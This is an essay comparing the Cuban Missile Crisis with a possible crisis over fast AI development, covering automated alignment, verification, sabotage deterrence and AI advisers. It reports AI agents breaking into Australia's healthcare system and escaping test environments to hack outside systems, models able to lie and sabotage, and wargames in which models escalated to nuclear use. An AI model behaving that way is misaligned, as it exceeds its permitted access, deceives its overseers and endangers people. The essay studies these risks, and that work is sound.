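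Some historians don't accept that the advisers deliberated well. Bernstein finds their conversation "sometimes spastic and frequently desultory," and notes that they hardly considered whether someone on either side might launch a weapon by mistake or in anger. On 18 October Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, wrote to Kennedy that he should try secret diplomacy first, since he could still turn to other measures if it failed. Kennedy and his advisers dropped the idea with little debate. Even if they had deliberated superbly, that alone wouldn't show that their deliberation prevented a war.

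### How likely the participants thought war was

If war was never likely, deliberation had little to prevent, but the participants' estimates of the risk differ enormously, and not all of them concern the same event. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who applies engineering risk assessment to nuclear war, collected several. The first three rows and the last row of the table below come from Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The other rows come from Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon consultant during the crisis, in a passage reproduced on a blog as *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

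| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, according to Sorensen | Between one in three and even | War with the Soviet Union |
| Bundy | One in 100 | A nuclear exchange |
| Dillon | No real risk | A nuclear exchange |
| Nitze, according to Ellsberg | One in ten | All-out war, apparently |
| Ellsberg | More than one in ten on 27 October | The start of all-out war |
| Hellman | More than one in ten | Full-scale nuclear war, in any crisis as severe as this one |

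Later writers, including one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), often treat Kennedy's figure as the odds of nuclear war. He may have meant any war with the Soviet Union. In that case, his estimate and Bundy's are consistent only if such a war had a 2 or 3 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. So low a chance is hard to believe, because the war might have begun with an invasion of Cuba, where the defenders had nearly a hundred tactical warheads. If the chance was one in four, Kennedy's odds of war imply an 8 to 12 per cent risk of nuclear war, close to Nitze's figure.

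The participants also had different information and different reasons to shade their estimates of the risk. Bundy knew about the private promise to remove the Jupiters, so he knew that Kennedy was looking hard for a way out. He was also optimistic about nuclear danger in general and believed it had shrunk every decade since 1945, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. Dillon had wanted to bomb the missiles, which is easier to defend if the risk was small. Kennedy and Sorensen had the opposite incentive, because greater danger makes a successful president look better. In October 1962, none of them knew about the nuclear torpedoes.

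Hellman explains his own figure by saying that humanity would be unlikely to survive ten crises this severe. If each carried a risk of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35 per cent. His estimates for particular incidents are shakier. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts the chance that B-59's crew would use the nuclear torpedo at around 25 per cent, on the grounds that one of the two officers involved wanted to. Counting officers is a poor way to measure such a risk, and the testimony doesn't establish that the two men ever disagreed about firing.

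McNamara and Acheson both judged the role of luck without estimating odds. McNamara recalled fearing during the crisis that he might not live to see another Saturday night. Decades later he said that both sides had "lucked out, absolutely lucked out," a remark Hatfield quotes in *Luck in war*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes a more generous remark, in which he called Khrushchev and Kennedy "lucky as well as wise." He was discussing how close the two countries had come to nuclear war without realising it.

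Dean Acheson had argued for an air strike and thought the blockade was a mistake. In a 1969 *Esquire* article answering Robert Kennedy's memoir, he attributed the blockade's success to plain dumb luck, because he thought it was lucky that Khrushchev backed down. He had an obvious reason to say so, since otherwise he would have had to admit that President Kennedy was right to reject his advice.

### What one peaceful ending can show

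The outcome proves little about how well leaders deliberated, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of war is one in two when leaders deliberate badly and one in five when they deliberate well. Suppose also that an observer who hasn't yet heard how a crisis ended thinks good and bad deliberation equally likely.

If there were 200 such crises, half handled well and half badly, eighty of the well-handled ones and fifty of the others would end peacefully. Good deliberation would have preceded eighty of the 130 peaceful endings, or about 62 per cent. Learning that a crisis ended peacefully should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance that it was handled well from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. The increase is small because a peaceful ending is only 1.6 times as likely after good deliberation (0.8) as after bad (0.5).

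That calculation concerns whether the leaders deliberated well. Knowing that they did would not establish whether their deliberation prevented war. In the example, eighty well-handled crises ended peacefully. Assuming that good deliberation never causes a war that bad deliberation would have avoided, about fifty of them would have ended peacefully even with bad deliberation. Good deliberation prevented war in the other thirty, or three in eight.

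More cases would help. If the leaders deliberated either well every time or badly every time, the observer would need to see seven peaceful endings in a row to be more than 95 per cent confident that they had deliberated well. Even good deliberators would have only about a one-in-five chance of seven peaceful endings in a row.

How strongly the peaceful ending suggests good deliberation depends on how much bad deliberation would have raised the risk of war. If the risk of nuclear war was one in 100 with good deliberation, as Bundy thought, and two in 100 with bad, a peaceful ending is almost no evidence either way. If bad deliberation would have led to war 95 times in 100, a peaceful ending raises the observer's confidence that the deliberation was good to about 94 per cent. Much therefore depends on what would have happened if Kennedy had bombed Cuba. Survival is strong evidence that somebody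 chose well if the Chiefs' plan meant nuclear war, as Sherwin is certain it did, but not if Dobbs's wider range of outcomes is more plausible.

A *New Yorker* review of *Gambling with Armageddon* quotes Sherwin as saying that nothing "could be further from the truth" than the idea that the wise counsel of ExComm members brought about a peaceful resolution. Even if Kennedy rejected bad advice, that would not show that they gave him much good advice.

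Hellman suggests learning more from the record by studying how each danger developed as well as how it ended. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has always landed on tails, but in 1962 it teetered on its edge first. His engineering example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one failure in ten had punctured a fuel tank, so anybody who had studied the tyres could have seen the danger before the crash. For October 1962, this method means asking which specific choices made a specific disaster less likely.

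### What other crises show

*Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) compared presidential decisions in nineteen international crises since the Second World War. The researchers looked in each crisis for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, such as considering too few options, searching poorly for information and failing to plan for setbacks. Janis, the psychologist behind the idea of groupthink, had earlier drawn up the list with Leon Mann. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. The more symptoms the researchers found, the worse the outcome tended to be on both measures.

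This is better evidence than a single success because it includes failures, but the correlation might arise because a very difficult crisis produces both hurried decisions and a bad result. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) tested something close to this in 31 cases from 1975 to 1993, with 21 foreign policy experts rating the outcomes. It found that the situation leaders faced made very little difference to the results, while the group's structure and the way it handled information were both significantly related to them.

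Hindsight is harder to remove, because Schafer and Crichlow scored the quality of decisions from case studies whose writers usually knew how the story ended. Historians look for ignored warnings when they explain a disaster but may not when they explain a success. The studies can show that careful procedures go with better results for American interests. But because none of these crises ended in nuclear war, even better scoring couldn't show how much those procedures reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

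Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used the missile crisis to test the 1987 study by Herek and his colleagues because it was the best documented of the study's nineteen crises. He argued that they had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good decision. Two years earlier Welch had helped to publish the tapes of 27 October, so he knew how misleading the early accounts could be. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

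Correcting one case out of nineteen might not change the overall result. But if the researchers misjudged the best-documented crisis, they may well have misjudged others with thinner records. Janis also had a settled view of this crisis, having already praised the ExComm for avoiding groupthink.

Historians have found signs of both good and bad deliberation in the crisis. Nobody followed up McCone's photograph of the Luna rocket, and the advisers neglected the possibility that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. Both look like symptoms on Janis's list. But Kennedy did reconsider a rejected option when he returned to the missile trade a week after declining to offer it. He then hid the trade from many of his advisers, which weakened their advice but probably made a settlement easier. It is not obvious how a count of symptoms should score that secrecy, so Welch's doubts about the criteria seem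 justified here.

### Why luck drops out of the story

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that scholars have neglected the role of luck, even though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. He examines how governments failed to learn from the missile crisis, particularly in France, where he finds some sources of this overconfidence especially strong. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If that assumption is wrong, future leaders cannot be counted on to feel the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962.

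Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, adds that scholarship on nuclear weapons suffers from a survivability bias. Historians can study only the crises that people survived. A general nuclear war might have left no conferences, memoirs or historians. The surviving record would therefore look reassuring whether the leaders had been skilful or lucky.

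Luck can become too easy an explanation, though. If Arkhipov did restrain his captain on B-59, his calm came from character and training, but he was aboard by chance. Both were necessary, so the outcome can't be divided into percentages of luck and judgement. It is more useful to ask how often the leaders' choices left the outcome to events they didn't control.

### Choices that left less to luck

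Deliberation may have reduced the number of times the leaders needed luck. Suppose a crisis contains five separate dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a war. The chance of avoiding war is 59 per cent. If better decisions remove two of the dangers, it rises to 73 per cent. The leaders still need luck with the other three, so a historian could truthfully say both that they were lucky and that they decided well.

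The move from an air strike to the quarantine is the best example of deliberation affecting the outcome. Hellman, who rates the danger of the crisis high, credits the week of secrecy with letting Kennedy and some of his advisers recognise the risks of an attack without public pressure to act. The air strike remained a real possibility until late. The White House had a second version of Kennedy's speech, which announced that the air force had bombed the missiles and that he had authorised further military action. The strike would have meant relying on Soviet officers in Cuba not to use tactical nuclear weapons if an invasion followed, and on Khrushchev not to retaliate in Berlin.

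By refusing to order a reprisal on 27 October, Kennedy avoided another situation in which the outcome would have depended on luck. He set aside what the ExComm had agreed earlier in the week, so the credit belongs more to his judgement than to the group's. In Moscow, the Presidium waited a few hours on 22 October before issuing an order that barred Pliyev from using nuclear weapons on his own authority. A less cautious order would have made the outcome depend more on one general's temper.

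The private promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey is weaker evidence that deliberation shaped the outcome, because Khrushchev had apparently agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba before the Presidium discussed the promise.

Some of the leaders' choices also created new dangers. The alert put nuclear missiles on the fighters in Alaska, and the quarantine sent destroyers to hunt submarines. An air strike would probably have come with an alert and a submarine hunt too, so these dangers don't cancel the quarantine's advantage. McNamara's signalling procedure was meant to reduce the danger at sea, but it apparently never reached the Soviet captains.

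## How a crisis over fast AI development would resemble 1962 and differ from it

Leaders facing fast AI development could copy the choices that left less to luck in 1962 only if their own crisis worked similarly. Several writers argued in 2026 that it would, though they imagined quite different crises.

### Who makes the comparison

In one version of an AI crisis, the president would have so little time that the first days would look more like the ExComm's deliberations than a treaty negotiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to come into force. A president who suddenly became alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might have only weeks to act, and would have to rely on a few advisers, incomplete intelligence about the rival and whatever means of inspection already existed.

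This is a plausible account of how such a crisis would begin. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could end theirs with a few letters and a private promise. An agreement to slow AI development would probably need years of detailed work afterwards, so the early decisions would only give negotiators time to work out a treaty.

The Channel 4 News journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, is more concerned with accidents. In June 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Australia's healthcare system and came close to private medical records. They belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered the break-in only in August, and in September it told the Australian government, which disclosed it that month. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked what would happen if an American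 agent hacked a Chinese website next. Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

President Kennedy faced the same question from the other side on 27 October 1962, when he could not tell whether Moscow had ordered the attack on Major Anderson's U-2. In both cases a government has to judge whether a hostile act was policy, and its reply could start a war that neither side wants. Of the published comparisons, this one most closely matches a particular event in the crisis. But the Soviet defence minister knew within hours what his officers had done, whereas OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agents had done.

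In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) expects the new Cuba to be Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced computer chips. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones because China can neither buy those chips freely nor make them at scale. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic built Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson thinks China's leader, Xi Jinping, might fear an American cyberattack in the meantime and move first. Xi could do so without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to resist.

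A customs claim would put the United States in roughly the position the quarantine put Khrushchev in, having to either challenge or accept a limited measure at sea. The comparison with Cuba works well because the scenario is a dispute between two governments over an island. AI is the reason for the dispute, but nobody has to decide whether an AI system is safe. Ferguson believes this crisis is much closer than most experts assume. He shows what Xi could reasonably fear but has less evidence of what Xi actually fears, mainly an article in which the head of Chinese state security calls for protecting strategic assets from the risks of new technology.

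Ferguson also likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. This comparison is hard to reconcile with one to the Cuban crisis, because by 1962 each side could destroy some of the other's cities. China can destroy some American cities today, so an American president with a large lead in cyberattack capability would still have a strong reason for restraint.

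The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, draws his comparisons from Cold War strategy more generally. One is the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but either can make an accident more likely. Kluth adds that AI agents are now helping to build the next generation of AI, as though the matches were striking themselves and making new matches. Amanda Taub (2026), in *एआई या तबाही* ("AI or catastrophe"), a New York Times column published in Hindi, also compares the nuclear brink of 1962 with the fear of an AI race.

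### The decisions that automated alignment postpones

Suppose AI systems at one company now do most of its research, and the time between new systems is shrinking. Some test results are worrying, though nobody is sure what they mean. A rival may be close behind. The head of the company, or a president, must decide whether to continue training the next system.

Like the quarantine, a company's decision to stop a training run can be reversed. Continuing may be harder to undo if the result is a system that people cannot control. But stopping the run would not make the company's existing systems safe, and its researchers might need those systems to find out what had gone wrong.

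A company that relies on automated alignment has already put off much of this decision. Its plan is to have AI systems work out how to align highly capable systems, so researchers don't have to do it now. This requires systems that are good enough to do the research but still safe enough for people to use the results. Nobody can judge whether a system meets both conditions until it exists. By then it can probably also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so the company has to judge the system just as time starts to run out.

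Suppose a company builds a new generation of its model once a year, and outside experts need three months to check the evidence that it is safe. If AI systems then make research ten times faster, the gap between generations shrinks to about five weeks, but the experts still need three months. The company can let AI systems do the checking, accept a less thorough check, or delay the next generation.

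Supporters of automated alignment reasonably reply that if all research speeds up, so does safety research, and five weeks might produce as much of it as a year did before. They add that early work on weak systems might not apply to strong ones anyway. This reply is most convincing where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as when people can rerun an experiment. It is less convincing about whether a system would remain under control if it had a real chance to escape, because nobody can safely test that.

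The second decision is whether to trust safety evidence that AI systems have produced. *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, Antena 3's Romanian account of a New York Times article, describes the work of the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit with eight employees. The centre is looking for mathematics that people could use to predict what an AI system will do. If it succeeds, people could check a mathematical argument for safety even if an AI system had written it. Without such a method, they may have to accept one AI system's assurance that its successor is safe, even though most of the centre's researchers believe that models have already shown they can lie, cheat and sabotage.

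Kennedy, like leaders in an AI crisis, had to rely on experts for evidence he could not read himself, but they had identified the missiles by their length, which anyone with the photograph and a ruler could have checked. An AI system's report that its successor is safe could be more like Marshal Biryuzov's report that palm trees would hide the missiles. Khrushchev accepted that report because it suited his plan, and a company that wanted to continue development would be tempted to accept the AI system's report for the same reason.

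The Presidium had also put off hard questions until the night Kennedy spoke. Fortunately, the blockade he announced left Khrushchev some time to think. If AI research were accelerating, however, the company's own systems would set the pace, and a rival's restraint would not slow them.

### Whether to pause while a rival continues

Donald Trump answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying "Whoever wins AI wins." If he is right, a country that pauses alone loses the race and still faces whatever its rival builds. Kluth's column describes three games that help show when this reasoning holds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses but survives. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can abandon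 the other to catch a rabbit alone.

Applied to AI, each game stands for a different set of beliefs about what would happen.

| Game | What the leader believes | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Winning alone is better than a shared pause, and falling behind is worse than both racing | Race | Race |
| Chicken | Winning alone is better than a shared pause, but both racing is worse than falling behind | Race | Pause |
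| Stag Hunt | A shared pause is better than winning alone, but falling behind is worse than both racing | Pause | Race |

Kluth hopes that the United States and China will move from the first two games to the third, but they cannot simply choose to, because which game they are in depends largely on whether the winner of the race would control what it had built. A leader who expects alignment to work will value winning highly. One who expects it to fail may prefer a shared pause even to victory, and then needs only good evidence that the rival has stopped to stop too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma such evidence isn't enough, because each side would still gain by cheating if it could escape the consequences. A leader might also believe that winning alone would be disastrous and that a second racer would make disaster more likely. The best choice would then be to pause whatever the rival did, a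 case that none of the three games covers.

How much a country would lose by pausing also depends on the size of its lead. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, puts the American lead over China at two to three months. Anthropic estimated that anybody else could match Mythos, an unusually capable model, in six to 18 months. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for the two countries' best models in general. A three-month pause would use up all of the shorter lead and between a sixth and a half of the longer one. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies copy American advances by "distillation", training their own models on the outputs of better ones. To the extent that this is true, an American pause would slow China down as well, because there would be less to copy.

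Leaders may also overestimate their rival. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think a slower American pace would let China win misjudge what China can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this gap in 1960, but the United States was in fact far ahead. The episode shows that a president can take office believing in a gap that better intelligence would have ruled out, though it doesn't show that current fears about China are also mistaken.

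### The two cases feature by feature

| Feature | October 1962 | A crisis over fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders | Two leaders, each with a small circle of advisers | At least two governments and the heads of several companies |
| Visibility | Photographs of missiles that analysts could measure | Test results that experts may read in opposite ways |
| Deadline | Estimated dates for each missile site | No agreed sign of the last safe moment |
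| Reversibility | Ships could turn back and missiles could go home | A company can restart a training run, but nobody can reliably recall a stolen or published model |
| Verification | Aircraft could count launchers but not warheads | Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the computers inside are doing |
| Who or what must give way | Khrushchev, who wanted things that Kennedy could offer | The rival government, and also a technical problem that no offer can solve |
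| Companies | Built the weapons and had no part in the decision | Build, own and run the systems |

The biggest difference is that an AI crisis would involve an unsolved technical problem. In 1962, Khrushchev could remove the main danger by withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. In an AI crisis, the American and Chinese presidents could agree on everything and still have AI systems that nobody knew how to align. Diplomacy could only give researchers more time to solve that problem, and nobody knows how much they need.

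Some of the dangers in 1962 also came from things no one could negotiate with. The batteries on Savitsky's submarine ran down whatever Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev, and the northern lights hid the stars Captain Maultsby was navigating by. But the confrontation had put those men at risk, so ending it removed most of the danger. An agreement between governments would remove the pressure of an AI race, but it would not make their existing AI systems any safer.

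Kluth says that the Cold War comparisons break down when AI models become players themselves, because AI lacks the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war, and each could count on the other's fear to some extent. An AI system that acted on its own aims might have no comparable fear for people to appeal to. This objection is serious, but the analogy has trouble even if AI systems have no real aims. Such a system can still do harm that its developers did not foresee, and there would be no opponent to write to, as Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev.

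### What the leaders could see

The second most damaging difference is that leaders might not agree on whether they were in danger. The participants' estimates of the risk varied widely in 1962 too, because they disagreed about whether anyone would fire a nuclear warhead, but nobody in the ExComm doubted what one would do to Washington.

With AI, experts disagree about the harm itself. Antena 3 reports that professional forecasters put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 1 per cent. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) recounts in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has put it at 50 per cent, explaining that he had no idea how to estimate the real number. Photographs like those of the missile sites in 1962 could not settle this disagreement for a president who consulted both kinds of expert.

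Leaders in 1962 also had more experience with nuclear weapons, which had existed for 17 years, than leaders now have with AI. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* draws a similar contrast between ordinary wars, which governments can analyse using a well-known playbook, and AI, which elected leaders do not understand well enough to regulate. The contrast is fair, but despite that experience the ExComm planned an invasion without knowing about the tactical warheads.

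There can be no agreed deadline without an agreed sign of danger. McNamara's deadline was vague, but it referred to something analysts could look for at a launch site. An AI company might recognise only afterwards that it had passed the point where its systems could escape control, or it might never reach that point despite repeated alarms. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A president would find the two hard to separate, because uncertainty about how close the rival was would itself be a reason to race.

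An AI crisis could also be much shorter than thirteen days. mikko, a user of the online forum LessWrong, imagines a Chinese laboratory reaching recursive self-improvement and gaining a possibly decisive advantage within hours or days. This is an extreme case, and the post does not show that progress could be so fast. Such a crisis would leave no time for rival drafting groups, and other governments might not even learn of it in time.

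### Checking that the other side has stopped

mikko also thinks that it would be much harder to verify a halt to AI development than the removal of missiles from Cuba. This is probably right, though verification in 1962 was less complete than people tend to remember. Castro refused to allow inspectors, so American ships and aircraft counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters. They never counted the tactical warheads, which they did not know about. The bargain held partly because the Americans cared most about the weapons that were easiest to see.

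AI has no equally visible part to count. A large data centre is harder to hide than a missile, but the same building can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors trying only to stop very large training runs could learn a good deal from chip deliveries and electricity use, but those measurements could miss a dangerous new method that needs little computing power.

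In the first days of a crisis, governments would have to use the inspection arrangements they already had. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists safeguards that eventually developed around nuclear weapons, including early-warning systems, export controls, and arms-control treaties with means of verifying them. Kennedy had only some of these. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main arms-control treaties after 1962, partly because the crisis had frightened them, so the lack of an AI treaty does not by itself make the two cases different. They differ because Kennedy could use spy planes to answer his most pressing question.

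Some opponents of an AI agreement doubt that China would keep it. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, cites trade agreements, saying China has taken their benefits while using its power to avoid enforcement. Cheating on trade is imperfect evidence about an AI agreement, because a government that feared losing control of its own AI systems would have a reason to comply that it lacks in trade. But a president could not rely on that fear without knowing whether Beijing felt it. Kennedy had just caught Khrushchev lying about the missiles, and he did not rely on Khrushchev's good faith either.

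Ferguson thinks China has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind and should fear American pre-emption. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up in the 1970s. But being behind could also lead China to take risks instead of negotiating, since the Soviet leaders were behind too when they put missiles in Cuba, before they agreed to any limits.

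### The companies

In 1962, Kennedy could order his forces to wait and Khrushchev could order his ships to turn round, and no missile manufacturer sat on the ExComm. A president in an AI crisis would need the cooperation of the companies that own the systems and employ most of the people who understand them. After the break-in in Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain, and Altman admitted that the agents had done things the company did not intend. Albanese was dealing directly with a foreign company over something the US government might also have had to answer for.

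The American government has limited means of finding out what AI companies know. In 1962 the CIA had its own cameras over Cuba, but a president today might learn about an AI danger only if a company decided to report it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. That review comes after training, and it would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. Ferguson notes that the government's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million, less than some senior researchers earn.

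The American AI companies are less independent than Ferguson suggests when he compares them to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, competing without any authority able to restrain them. A president can control exports and use emergency powers, and a company would probably not openly defy a direct order during a national emergency. In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, asked his own industry to slow down. Altman agreed, but Trump objected. The companies weaken the comparison with 1962 mainly because they learn of the danger first and can make irreversible choices before any president knows there is a crisis. Once the president is involved, their role might be similar to that of the Joint Chiefs, who also had their own expertise and interests and controlled the details of every plan.

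### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that cannot verify that its rivals have paused AI development may try to force them to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if the other can still destroy it in return. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing to superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) cites this argument against Trump's policy of winning the AI race.

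Sabotage has some of the quarantine's advantages. A cyberattack could ruin a training run without killing anyone, while the air strike on Cuba that the Joint Chiefs proposed would have killed thousands. The attacker could also start small and stop if the other side agreed to talk.

But under mutual assured destruction, governments retaliate against a nuclear attack, which none of them could miss. In an AI race, each side would have to infer a bid for monopoly from chip purchases, secrecy and rumours, and decide when the bid was serious enough to justify an attack. Kennedy's advisers misread Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles even though they had photographs of them. A government could watch, warn and then act if progress took months, but if it took days, as in mikko's scenario, sabotage would work only if the attacker already had hidden access to the other side's data centres.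 Anyone who discovered that access could take it for preparation for war.

A saboteur could not be certain of destroying every copy of a model, just as General Sweeney could not promise to destroy every missile. Any surviving copies would belong to a government that had just been attacked. Even successful deterrence would discourage only a deliberate bid for monopoly. A company could still lose control of a system while only trying to keep up with its competitors.

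### Whether there would be one crisis at all

The Cipher Brief article argues that AI advances continuously, with no single threshold that gives a country a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It adds that competitors copy each other's advances within months, and that a country gains more from using AI throughout its economy than from building the best model first. Antena 3 mentions experts who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) objects more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. If these sceptics are right, a president preparing for a short crisis like that of 1962 might neglect slower decisions that matter more.

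However, gradual progress would not rule out a sudden crisis. The Soviet missiles became operational one site at a time and, in Kennedy's view, added little to the military threat, but their discovery set off a crisis at once. A leaked test result or an attack by a company's agents could also set off a sudden crisis, even if the technology had crossed no threshold that week. The Cipher Brief's argument is also mainly about advantage over China, but a company could lose control of a system without gaining any such advantage.

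The sceptics have a better case against the assumption that one crisis would bring governments together. Garton Ash puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent, but fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not unite them. He finds the think tank Chatham House too optimistic for saying that a major crisis could. In 1962 the fear of war gave two leaders a reason to settle a specific dispute. After an AI disaster, governments might blame each other or the company concerned, fix the particular fault and carry on.

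There might be many such episodes, none obviously decisive. In the months before Garton Ash wrote in August 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. If development continues in this way, company staff may have to decide repeatedly whether to trust safety evidence produced by AI. Each new system might be only slightly more capable than the last, and perhaps no single decision would seem important enough to take to a president.

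## How AI advisers change deliberation in a crisis

The people making such a decision, whether a president or a company's staff, will probably consult AI systems. American officers and analysts already use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises cover the final order but not the estimates and lists of options that reach a leader first. In 1962, such estimates and lists did much to determine what Kennedy could choose.

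### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report in which an analyst claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

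Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings in the standard format for official intelligence reports, and sent them out.

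The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because officers are used to trusting formal reports. The analysts of October 1962 also wrote formal evaluations, but stated in them that they had found no warheads. A chatbot that turns rough notes into a polished report can easily drop such an admission. Nobody has published the report on the ship, so we cannot tell whether that happened here.

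The story rests on four unnamed sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, the source of the intelligence on the manifest, replied to CNN's questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reported no official statement from either, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* had no answer from the Defense Department at publication. No official confirmation or denial seems to have followed by early October. The accounts differ over who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst and Ynetnews to the chatbot, though both could be right if the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer unchecked.

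If the sources are right, a single late check prevented the boarding. One of them told CNN that the report "almost started a war," and Biddle (2026) makes the same claim in the title *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. That claim goes further than the evidence, because a war would also have required China to answer the boarding with force and the United States to fight back. The United States did come close to boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds, which is serious in itself.

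People make such mistakes without AI, as when radar operators mistakenly reported a missile heading for Tampa in 1962. But a chatbot can produce a plausible report much faster than an office can check one. The American government has no single standard for verifying the output of its various AI tools, according to experts in a CNN report cited by Hindustan Times.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

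Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play through simulated ones. This work began in 2024 with studies such as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which ran a wargame among eight invented nations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

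Each model led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that model about the accident.

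The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

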